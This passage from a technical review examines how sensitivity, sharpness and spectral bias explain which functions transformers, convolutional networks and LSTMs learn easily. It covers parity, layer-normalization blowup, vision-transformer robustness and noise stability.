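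Flipping one bit therefore changes a head's output by an amount proportional to 1/N, and adding layers does not change this scaling. After the first layer, the vector at the flipped position has changed a lot, and every other vector has changed by about 1/N. In the next layer, the flipped position changes the average by about 1/N, and all the other positions together change it by about another 1/N. The perceptron layers multiply these differences by a factor that does not depend on N. If the transformer takes its answer from a position other than the flipped one, the answer also changes by only about 1/N.

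This bound fits the difficulty with parity, but it also seems to rule out returning the first bit, which transformers learn easily. Larger attention scores are one way to avoid this limit. If the first position has a score of ln N and all the others have a score of 0, the first position gets N/(2N − 1), or about half, of the attention. That score is only 4.6 at N = 100 and 9.2 at N = 10,000. But a head's attention weights add up to 1, so large scores can raise the influence of a few bits but not of all N at once.

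### Layer normalization as an amplifier

Layer normalization can raise the influence of every bit, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be tiny. The divisor for a vector y is √(var(y) + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the earlier layers map a string of length N to (1/N, −1/N) if it has an even number of ones and to (−1/N, 1/N) if it has an odd number. The standard deviation is 1/N, so with ε = 0 layer normalization outputs (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for any N. With ε = 0.00001, the first entry is ±0.95 for N = 100, ±0.30 for N = 1,000 and ±0.03 for N = 10,000.

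Hahn and Rofin call this amplification "blowup". For each layer, they take the largest value of 1 + 1/√(var(y) + ε) over all positions, then multiply the results across layers. If the smallest standard deviations in a two-layer transformer are 0.1 and 0.5, and ε = 0, the blowup is 11 × 3 = 33.

Layer normalization is the only strong amplifier as long as the network's weights and the vectors that encode positions stay bounded. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer transformer that computes parity without layer normalization. For strings with few enough ones, the network attends to the position whose number equals the count of ones, then checks whether that position is even or odd. It splits other strings into groups first. The position vectors contain numbers as large as i^10 at position i (10^20 at position 100), which makes neighboring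 positions easy to tell apart.

A one-layer transformer without layer normalization cannot compute parity with any choice of weights. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that its average sensitivity is at most √N times a power of log N, far below parity's N. Each head outputs a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, so the answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. On a typical string, few single-bit flips change any of these signs. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) adds that if a ratio of polynomials processes the heads' outputs, the number of heads times the degree must grow in proportion to N to compute parity.

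### The price of high sensitivity

For transformers of any depth, Hahn and Rofin prove a tradeoff. If a transformer with H heads per layer computes a function f with average sensitivity as(f), then

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ as(f)/√(N log N) − H/N

The average is over all strings. C grows with the size of the weights and also depends on the size of the position vectors, so the four-layer parity network is not a counterexample. C does not depend on the first layer's attention scores, because most strings contain many zeros and many ones. On those strings, all the bits together have only a limited effect on first-layer attention, however large the scores are. A transformer can therefore pick out single bits in its first layer without raising C.

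The table gives the first term on the right. C is unknown, so only the growth with N matters.

| Function | Average sensitivity | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | N | 4.7 | 33 |
| Majority | about √(2N/π) | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Parity needs larger weights or more blowup as strings get longer, but the other two functions do not, at least on average. Majority does need blowup on strings with almost equal numbers of zeros and ones, where flipping any one of about half the bits changes the answer. At N = 101, these strings make up 16 percent of all strings, and the share shrinks as N grows.

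Hahn and Rofin checked the tradeoff between weight size and blowup by training transformers with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. For every function, networks with smaller weights had more blowup. For parity, longer strings also required larger weights or more blowup, while for the other functions length made no visible difference.

Transformers struggle to learn parity even though it can be expressed as a majority of majorities, and they learn majority well. A string has an odd number of ones exactly when, at more than half of its ones, the count of ones so far exceeds half the total number of ones. With three ones, the count exceeds half the total at the second and third, which is two out of three. With four, it does so only at the third and fourth, which is exactly half. Hahn and Rofin point out that each majority contributes a sensitivity of about √N and that the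 two multiply to N. They conclude that description length alone cannot explain which functions transformers learn easily.

### Tiny weight changes destroy parity

A transformer that relies on large blowup is fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure this by its sharpness: they move the weights a distance ρ in a random direction and average the squared change in the output over strings and directions. They prove that if the width is more than 12 times the number of layers and the outputs are −1 or +1, then for long strings the sharpness is at least about

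as(f)/N

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. The bound holds however small ρ is. For parity it is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0, so the shifted network has lost track of the answer. For majority and the first bit, as(f)/N goes to zero, and the theorem implies nothing.

The order of the limits matters because any given weight change makes the transformer fail to compute parity once the strings are long enough, whereas at any fixed length, a small enough change does no harm.

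The proof uses the fact that large blowup requires a vector whose D entries are nearly equal just before normalization. A random change to the bias at that point moves the vector in D − 1 directions that affect its spread, and the entries end up nearly equal only if the vector lands very close to the required position in all of them. Making the required spread ten times smaller lowers the bound on the probability of reaching it by a factor of 10^(D−1), which is 10^128 for D = 129. A random change therefore almost always greatly reduces the blowup and the sensitivity. A function of much lower sensitivity has its Fourier weight at lower degrees, so it must differ from parity on many strings.

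Hahn and Rofin then measured the sharpness of trained two-layer transformers of width 128. They trained ten networks for each function at each length from 4 to 30 bits, kept those that fitted the function, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

| Function | Rise in sharpness per added bit | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
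| First bit | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Mean of all bits | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

Parity's sharpness rose about 28 times as fast as majority's and was already near the theoretical limit of 1 at 30 bits. Attempts to train comparable parity networks on much longer strings failed, so the direct evidence for parity stops there. In smaller networks trained on longer strings, sharpness kept rising for majority but hardly changed for the first-bit function.

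The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not how training reaches it, but the training curves suggest that the two are connected. In networks learning the parity of 25 bits, sharpness rose steeply when the loss dropped to zero. Gradient descent has difficulty finding a solution that works only within a tiny region of weight space. The same fragility explains why parity networks fail on strings longer than those they trained on, since even a slight deviation from an exact solution causes failure at some length.

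Another experiment tested whether sharpness also affects which function a network learns from partial data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labeled by random functions, and recorded each network's answers on all 1,024. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the difference was greater with fewer training strings. When the researchers trained new networks on the complete tables of both kinds of function, those that fitted the learned functions had lower sharpness than those that fitted the originals. A preference for flat solutions would produce this result, but the result does not prove that flatness guided the training.

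### Writing out the intermediate steps

A transformer can compute parity easily if it writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. For the string 1011 it would write 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new digit depends only on the previous digit and the next input bit:

t_i = t_(i−1) XOR x_i

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Flipping either input changes t_i, but flipping any other bit does not, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 at any string length. Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this result for any machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each step is then a sparse function, which transformers learn well, but the number of steps grows with the string's length.

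They confirmed this with a small transformer trained to write out the partial parities. Its sharpness stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits and did not clearly increase with length.

### Strings that no single flip affects

Average sensitivity does not show how sensitivity varies between strings. Kövér and colleagues use the sensitivity profile, which counts the strings with each sensitivity from 0 to N. For three-bit majority, two strings have sensitivity 0 and six have sensitivity 2. For the function that returns the first bit, every string has sensitivity 1, and for parity every string has sensitivity 3. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes replacing average sensitivity with a measure of how well the output withstands noise in all the inputs at once.

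Their first result is that a fixed transformer with a positive ε computes a constant function on long enough inputs if its outputs keep a fixed margin. This means the output must be at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, with the same ξ at every length, so outputs for different answers are at least 2ξ apart. A positive ε bounds the blowup, so flipping one bit changes the output by at most c/N for some constant c. Once the length N exceeds c/(2ξ), no single flip can change the answer. Single flips can turn any string into any other of the same length, so all strings of that length get the same answer.

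This result rules out even majority and the first bit, but it depends on the margin. A single head that averages the bits and subtracts ½ has the right sign for majority at any odd length, although its output on the closest cases shrinks as 1/(2N). The constant c can also be very large. With two layers and ε = 0.00001, the blowup can reach about 100,000, and the bound multiplies the blowups of the two strings, so c can include a factor of about 10^10.

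With ε = 0, the blowup has no upper limit, but large values require unlikely weights. Kövér and colleagues consider transformers of width D with L layers and weights drawn uniformly from a bounded set. They prove that, with probability 1, such a transformer has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero once N is large enough. Parity, sparse parity and the first bit have no such strings, so the transformers that compute them at all lengths fill a volume of exactly zero in weight space.

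Comparing transformers with uniformly random functions shows whether transformers have more low-sensitivity strings than most functions do. In a uniformly random function, a given string has sensitivity zero only if all N of its neighbors share its output, which has probability 2^(−N). There are 2^N strings, so the expected number with sensitivity zero is 1. For large N, the probability of having at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. A uniformly random function often has one or a few such strings, while almost every transformer has a number that grows as a power of N once N is large enough.

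### What "unlearnable" means at real lengths

Kövér and colleagues call the first bit provably unlearnable for long enough inputs, yet every transformer they trained on it, with strings of length 100, learned it perfectly. These results are compatible because the theorem cannot apply at that length. For width D = 129 and L = 2 layers, the exponent in the bound is 128/4 − 5 = 27. At N = 100, the theorem would require 100^27 = 10^54 strings of sensitivity zero, but only 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of that length exist. N^27 stays above 2^N until N reaches 208, so the theorem can apply to this network only for inputs of at least that length. The true threshold could be far higher, because the proof contains constants that the researchers do not calculate. For narrow, deep networks, with D − 1 below 10L, the exponent is negative and the bound rules nothing out.

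Attention scores give a more direct estimate of the input length N at which the first bit becomes difficult. A head whose score for the first position is 10 higher than for the others gives that position at least half of its attention until N is about e^10, or 22,000. A network with fixed weights eventually fails, but the length at which it fails grows exponentially with this difference in scores.

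Kövér and colleagues contrast the first bit with majority, which has so many strings of sensitivity zero that their theorem does not exclude it. They conjecture that the transformers computing majority fill a positive volume, but the lemma behind their theorem implies the opposite for this network. For any string chosen in advance, the lemma bounds the probability that flipping some single bit reverses a random transformer's answer. With D = 129 and L = 2, the bound shrinks roughly as N^(−30). If we choose one string of each length, with the numbers of zeros and ones as nearly equal as possible, these probabilities have a finite sum, so almost every transformer has such a flip at only finitely many lengths. Majority requires one at every length, so almost every transformer fails to compute majority too, at a fixed margin and for long enough strings.

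The same reasoning applies to any function that is not constant on long strings, so the zero-volume result does not distinguish the functions that transformers learn from those they don't. The average sensitivity in Hahn and Rofin's tradeoff distinguishes parity from majority and the first bit, and it agrees with their measurements at short lengths.

### From random weights to trained ones

Kövér and colleagues found low sensitivity in random transformers under all four initialization schemes they tried. They drew 500 networks for each scheme, with two to six layers and widths from 16 to 1,024, and the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity at or near zero. This result is much stronger than the theorem's guarantee of only a polynomial number of such strings. The networks had a small positive ε, so the theorem for ε = 0 does not strictly apply to them.

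Kövér and colleagues argue that the bias also constrains training. If training resembled random sampling from the weight settings that fit the data, a function with zero volume before training would still have zero volume afterward. But this argument only works for infinitely many lengths. At length 100 there are finitely many strings, and a transformer's outputs normally vary continuously with its weights. If one transformer returns the first bit with some margin, so do all transformers with nearly identical weights, and together they have a positive volume. The theorem does not give the size of that volume, which is what matters in practice.

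Training can also reach functions that random transformers almost never compute. The networks that Kövér and colleagues trained to output the first bit had a sensitivity of 1 on the strings they checked, and those trained on majority had sensitivities near 0 and 50, as the targets require. Only the networks trained on parity failed to match their target's sensitivity. Training data can therefore overcome the initial tendency toward low sensitivity, at least when the target does not depend on too many bits at once.

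The tendency is clearest when two functions fit the data almost equally well. Peters and colleagues built tasks with noisy inputs in which a "trap" function had almost the same error as the target but much lower sensitivity. Transformers trained on these tasks moved toward the trap and did not learn the target.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) examines whether sensitivity predicts what transformers learn. Altabaa and colleagues classed a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length N, and trained a four-layer transformer of width 256 on inputs of up to 256 symbols. The prediction was right for six of the nine tasks it covered. Parity was the only task classed as hard, and the networks could not fit even its training data, which Altabaa and colleagues interpret as a failure of optimization. Transformers learned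 majority and sparse parity, and some trained on 8 to 32 bits still solved these tasks at 256 bits. The three wrong predictions were for low-sensitivity tasks that the network failed to learn, including binary addition. High sensitivity is thus a good warning that a transformer will fail to learn a task, but it does not predict every failure.

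## Convolution and attention on images and text

The average sensitivity that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured is defined by flipping input bits, so it does not apply directly to images and text. The theorems of Hahn and Rofin and of Kövér and colleagues also cover only bit strings. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the measure to real data and compares transformers with convolutional networks, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and LSTMs.

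### Noise in one patch or one word

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Vasudeva and colleagues add random noise to each patch in turn and check whether the predicted class changes. Sensitivity is the fraction of patches where the noise changes the prediction, averaged over images and noise draws. For text, they add the noise to a token's vector. They chose this over swapping in a random word because they wanted a small change, like a bit flip that moves to a neighboring input, and a random word may be far from the original.

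They measured sensitivity on training examples to see what kind of function each network had used to fit its data. The table gives the results in percent. The image networks within each row had similar accuracy. The noise level differs between datasets, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 and 0.50 | ResNet-18: 8.3; ConvMixer: 8.3; DenseNet-121: 36.7 |
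| SVHN | 1.5 | ResNet-18: 5.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | Convolutional: 4.5; MLPs: 5.1 and 5.6 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 1.9 | ConvNeXt: 3.4 |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | 0.2 | LSTM: 15 |
| QQP (question pairs) | 3 | LSTM: 9 |

DenseNet and ConvNeXt, like ResNet, are convolutional networks. ConvMixer cuts images into patches, as a ViT does, but combines them by convolution instead of attention. It was as sensitive as ResNet-18, so using patches does not alone explain the low sensitivity of ViTs.

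In the text tasks, the network decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The transformer was a four-layer RoBERTa trained from scratch, in which every token can attend to all the others. The MRPC result is hard to interpret because about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, and a network that almost always answered "paraphrase" would also score close to zero. QQP has about 90 times as many training examples and is the more informative test.

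LSTMs were most sensitive to the last tokens they read, while RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across positions. GPT-2, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, had an overall sensitivity between the two and was also more sensitive to recent tokens.

The gap depends heavily on the kind of noise. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the whole image, sensitivity was 1.7 percent for ResNet-18 and 0.8 percent for the ViT, a factor of 2, compared with 17 for noise in one patch. On QQP the factor fell from 3 to 2.2. They prefer noise in one patch because it separates the architectures more clearly, but the comparison suggests that much of the ViT's advantage on images is specific to local noise.

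Their theory does not explain the gap either. For very wide transformers with a simplified attention layer, they prove the same weak ordering of eigenvalues that Yang and Salman proved for MLPs, and they acknowledge that this result does not distinguish transformers from other networks.

### Low sensitivity without few inputs

On bit strings, functions of low sensitivity often depend on few bits. To separate these two properties, Vasudeva and colleagues used artificial sequences of 50 tokens, which a single attention layer could classify either by finding a marker token that identifies the class or by taking a majority vote among a larger set of tokens.

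In one version, each sequence contained three copies of the marker and a vote of 3 to 2. Replacing one marker leaves two, but replacing one vote can reverse the majority, so the marker rule is less sensitive, and the layer learned it. In another version, with one marker and a vote of 12 to 5, the majority rule is less sensitive, and the layer learned that rule instead.

The layer thus learned the less sensitive rule even when that rule depended on more kinds of tokens. But the less sensitive rule also had the stronger signal each time (three markers against a majority of one, then a majority of seven against one marker). Gradient descent usually fits stronger signals sooner, which could explain this result without any preference for low sensitivity.

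### Robustness and flat minima

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with 14 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and digital noise. The ViTs were more accurate than the convolutional networks on almost all of them. To separate the effect of sensitivity from that of architecture, they trained more ViTs, either on noisy copies of the images or with a penalty for changes in output when noise was added to one patch. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, mainly for noise and blur. This is good evidence that lower sensitivity protects against disturbances similar to the training noise, but weaker evidence that it explains the ViTs' advantage on images with fog or snow.

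The penalty also led to a flatter minimum. Small random changes to the weights altered 40 percent of the ViT's predictions with the penalty and 53 percent without it. A linear model shows why the two properties might go together. Its output is w·x, and changing the input by Δx has the same effect as changing the weights by

Δw = (w·Δx) x/‖x‖²

An output that barely responds to input noise therefore barely responds to the matching weight changes. However, the experiment compares one ViT with and without a penalty, so it does not show that ViTs have flatter minima than convolutional networks.

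### What convolution builds in

A convolutional layer restricts which functions a network can compute easily. Suppose a layer maps a 32 × 32 grayscale image to another of the same size. If every output depends on every pixel, the layer has 1,024², or about a million, weights. If each output depends only on a 3 × 3 neighborhood, it has about 9,200. If all positions also share the same filter, as in a convolutional layer, it has nine.

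Local filters and shared weights make functions simple in the sense that they can be described briefly, as one small rule applied at every position. Such functions can still be very sensitive. A single filter, followed by a maximum over positions, can detect whether an image contains an isolated bright pixel. On a black image with 1,024 pixels, brightening any one of them changes the answer. A function that detects whether the top left pixel is bright has an average sensitivity of only 1, but a network that pools (combines its filter outputs over all positions) discards most of the information needed to compute it. Convolution with pooling therefore favors functions that do not depend on where a pattern is, but these functions can still respond to small changes in the image.

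*Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) shows that random convolutional networks with infinitely many channels and no pooling have the same prior over functions whether or not positions share their filters. A channel is the set of outputs from one filter.

This happens because the output layer has separate random weights for each position. Sharing filters correlates the signals at different positions, but the independent output weights cancel these correlations on average. The covariance between the outputs for two images then depends only on comparisons at matching positions, so a cat on the left and the same cat on the right count as unrelated patterns. Pooling prevents this cancellation. Novak and colleagues note that weight sharing helps finite networks trained with SGD, so at least part of its benefit must come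 from training or finite width.

There are few direct measurements of untrained convolutional networks. Mingard and colleagues found lopsided outputs, but we can't infer from them how sensitivity or frequency in random convolutional networks compares with that in random ViTs.

### Frequency in trained convolutional networks

More evidence exists for trained networks. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured frequency in two ways that do not require a grid of inputs. They first added a wave to the CIFAR-10 training labels by moving part of each correct label's probability to the other classes, in an amount that oscillated with the norm of the image's pixel vector. Networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest frequencies within 250 epochs.

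Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily. Hong and colleagues had found a stronger spectral bias in wider ReLU networks with one input, so the effect of width in that simple case does not carry over here.

For the other measurement, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually blended one test image into another, recorded the predicted probabilities along this path, and calculated how much of their variation was at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the predictions of more accurate networks had lower frequencies on paths between images of the same class and higher frequencies on paths between classes. The same pattern appeared with longer training, more data and better data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). On ImageNet, the gap between the two kinds of path also grew during training, but frequencies within a class fell for ResNets and rose for some other networks.

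A single complexity score for the whole network would hide this pattern, but part of the pattern may just reflect confidence. If the difference between two classes' scores rises steadily from −2 to 2 along a path, the predicted probability rises gradually from 0.12 to 0.88. If training multiplies the scores by ten, the same rise takes up only the middle tenth of the path. The function then has a higher frequency between classes and is flatter elsewhere, although the class boundary has not moved.

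### A measure based on image frequency

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* avoids the problem of output size by measuring simplicity bias as a ratio, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The researchers split each image into low, middle and high frequencies, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. To measure the network's response to one band, they blend only that band of an image into the same band of another and add up the changes in the network's score, relative to the size of the change in the image. The ratio is the response to low frequencies divided by the response to high ones.

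OpenAI trained CLIP models to match images with captions. After further training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.57 for a CLIP model with a ResNet-101, 1.59 for one with a ResNet-50 and 3.18 for one with a ViT. An older measure, based on total output change, gave almost the same value for ResNet-50 and the ViT.

However, the frequencies in an image are different from the frequencies of the function a network computes on it. A network that measures how strongly an image resembles a fine checkerboard computes a weighted sum of the pixels, which is one of the simplest possible functions, but it would count as complex by this ratio. The ratio is therefore a more direct measure of which image features a network uses than of how complicated its function is.

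To change the bias, the researchers replaced ReLU in the ResNets with smoother versions, controlled by a parameter β that equals 1 for ordinary ReLU. In the ViT, they multiplied the layer normalization weights by a factor γ. Lowering β or γ is meant to strengthen the bias. The table compares several settings after training on each task. The CIFAR variants are the original test images and two newly collected sets, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs. The PGD attack uses the network's gradients to find small pixel changes that cause errors.

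| Network | Ratio | CIFAR variants | iWildCam | Under PGD attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 1.59 | 90.7 | 34.9 | 41.2 | 79.7 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8 | 36.5 | 28.1 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-101, β = 1 | 0.57 | 91.8 | 35.9 | 33.9 | 84.2 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.8 | 0.58 | 92.5 | 37.7 | 22.4 | 85.7 |
| ViT, γ = 1.2 | 2.77 | 93.7 | 36.0 | 22.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT, γ = 1 | 3.18 | 93.7 | 35.3 | 21.7 | 91.4 |
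| ViT, γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 94.0 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 90.5 |

The iWildCam column gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the other results are accuracies in percent. Smoother activations slightly improved the ResNets on natural and corrupted images but made them much easier to attack. The researchers conclude that how strong the bias should be depends on the task and the architecture.

The link to the measured bias is uncertain. For ResNet-101, β = 0.8 barely changed the ratio, yet accuracy under attack fell by more than 11 points. The researchers suspect numerical problems in that measurement. Accuracy may also have fallen because smoother activations give the attacker more useful gradients. In another test, attacks designed on smoothed networks usually worked slightly better against a different, unmodified network. The paper lists this as a case where a stronger bias improves robustness,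 but the experiment varied only the network used to design the attack, not the network being attacked.

CLIP can also classify images without further training on a task. With the best β for each dataset, ResNet-50's accuracy rose on five of eight datasets, by at most 3.1 points. Choosing β this way could not lower accuracy, because β = 1 was one of the options.

The architectures differed most under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels. The unmodified ViT kept 92.6 percent accuracy, while the ResNets kept 15.6 and 17.9 percent. This fits the ViTs' low sensitivity to noise in one patch, since both tests disturb pixels locally.

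### A few influential tokens

Average sensitivity is the sum of all the inputs' influences, so it does not show how evenly that influence is spread. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* argues that it therefore misses an important property of language models. The researchers measured each token's influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Google's Gemma as the average size of the output's gradient with respect to that token. Only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. A theorem that limits the number of influential inputs in functions of low average sensitivity would allow up to 1,024.

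That comparison overstates the problem, because with only 256 tokens a limit of 1,024 rules out nothing, and at most ten inputs can each have a tenth of any total. The influence is still concentrated. Five tokens with at least a tenth each account for at least half of it, whereas an even split would give each token 0.4 percent.

The first and last tokens had the most influence. Vasudeva and colleagues found that influence was spread more evenly across tokens in RoBERTa, but they trained a small version from scratch and counted changed predictions instead of measuring gradients. They also cite evidence that random attention layers can respond more strongly to a change in one word than fully connected layers do. A network can be very sensitive to a few tokens even if it is insensitive to most of them.

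The proposed alternative, noise stability, disturbs all the inputs at once. For bits, each one keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise gets a new random value. Noise stability is the average product of the outputs before and after. If W_k is the function's weight at degree k, noise stability equals

Σ ρ^k W_k

whereas average sensitivity, the average degree, is Σ k W_k.

Average sensitivity and noise stability can lead to different conclusions about simplicity when a function has a little weight at a very high degree. A function with all its weight at degree 2 has an average sensitivity of 2. A function with 99 percent of its weight at degree 1 and 1 percent at degree 100 has almost the same average sensitivity, 1.99. At ρ = 0.9, their noise stabilities are 0.81 and 0.89, so the second function is simpler by that measure.

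The researchers used both measures to bound the weight at degrees of 15 or more in four language models, and noise stability gave the tighter bound each time. For RoBERTa, the bound fell from 0.19 to 0.02. This advantage is not general. For a function that copies one bit, the true weight at those degrees is zero, and the bounds are 0.067 from average sensitivity and 0.126 from noise stability at ρ = 0.9. (The paper's formula for the noise stability bound has a sign error, which this calculation corrects.)

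Noise stability cannot be used to detect dependence on a few tokens either. The functions x1 and (x1 + … + xN)/√N have all their weight at degree 1, so they have the same average sensitivity and noise stability, even though the first depends on one input and the second on all N equally. Distinguishing them requires measuring the influence of each token separately.

The researchers also rewarded noise stability during training. A small transformer then learned addition modulo 113 in about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. However, the reward requires an extra pass through the network at each step, which adds roughly a third to the computation per step and cancels most of the gain from needing fewer steps. On English text, the steps needed to reach 70 percent accuracy fell from 4,000 to 1,000, but the model had a width of 30, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and only 1,000 training sequences.

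The noise stability experiments include no convolutional networks or LSTMs, so they have not yet changed the comparison between architectures. The closest evidence is a test in which Vasudeva and colleagues spread noise over the whole input. Transformers were still less sensitive, but only by a factor of about two.

### Other differences between the networks

The architectures in these comparisons also had different training settings. On CIFAR-10, Vasudeva and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.2 for the ViTs and 0.001 for ResNet-18. A higher learning rate can lead SGD to flatter and less sensitive solutions, so some of the 17-fold gap may come from the optimizer settings. Switching the smaller-scale ViT from SGD to Adam made little difference, but that test did not change the optimizer for the convolutional networks.

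The difference in size is a larger problem on ImageNet, where the ViT has about 300 million weights and the ConvNeXt about 29 million. The two models were also pretrained with different recipes. Data augmentation alone can change the result, as the ViTs trained on noisy images show. The ImageNet gap is less than a factor of two, smaller than the gap between the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

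Patch size affects both the network and the sensitivity measure. Patches of 4 × 4 pixels divide a CIFAR-10 image into 64 tokens, while 8 × 8 patches would give 16. With the larger patches, each token would have a larger share of the attention, and each sensitivity test would alter four times as many pixels. Vasudeva and colleagues found that changing the ViT's depth and number of attention heads had almost no effect on sensitivity, but they used only one patch size for each dataset.

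The CLIP models avoid one of these problems because they were all trained on the same images and captions. Further training can still reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-50's ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency response from about 0.8 to 1.59, while ResNet-101's fell from about 1.1 to 0.57. The text comparison is the best controlled, since RoBERTa and the LSTM had the same number of layers, optimizer, learning rate and training data, and neither was pretrained.
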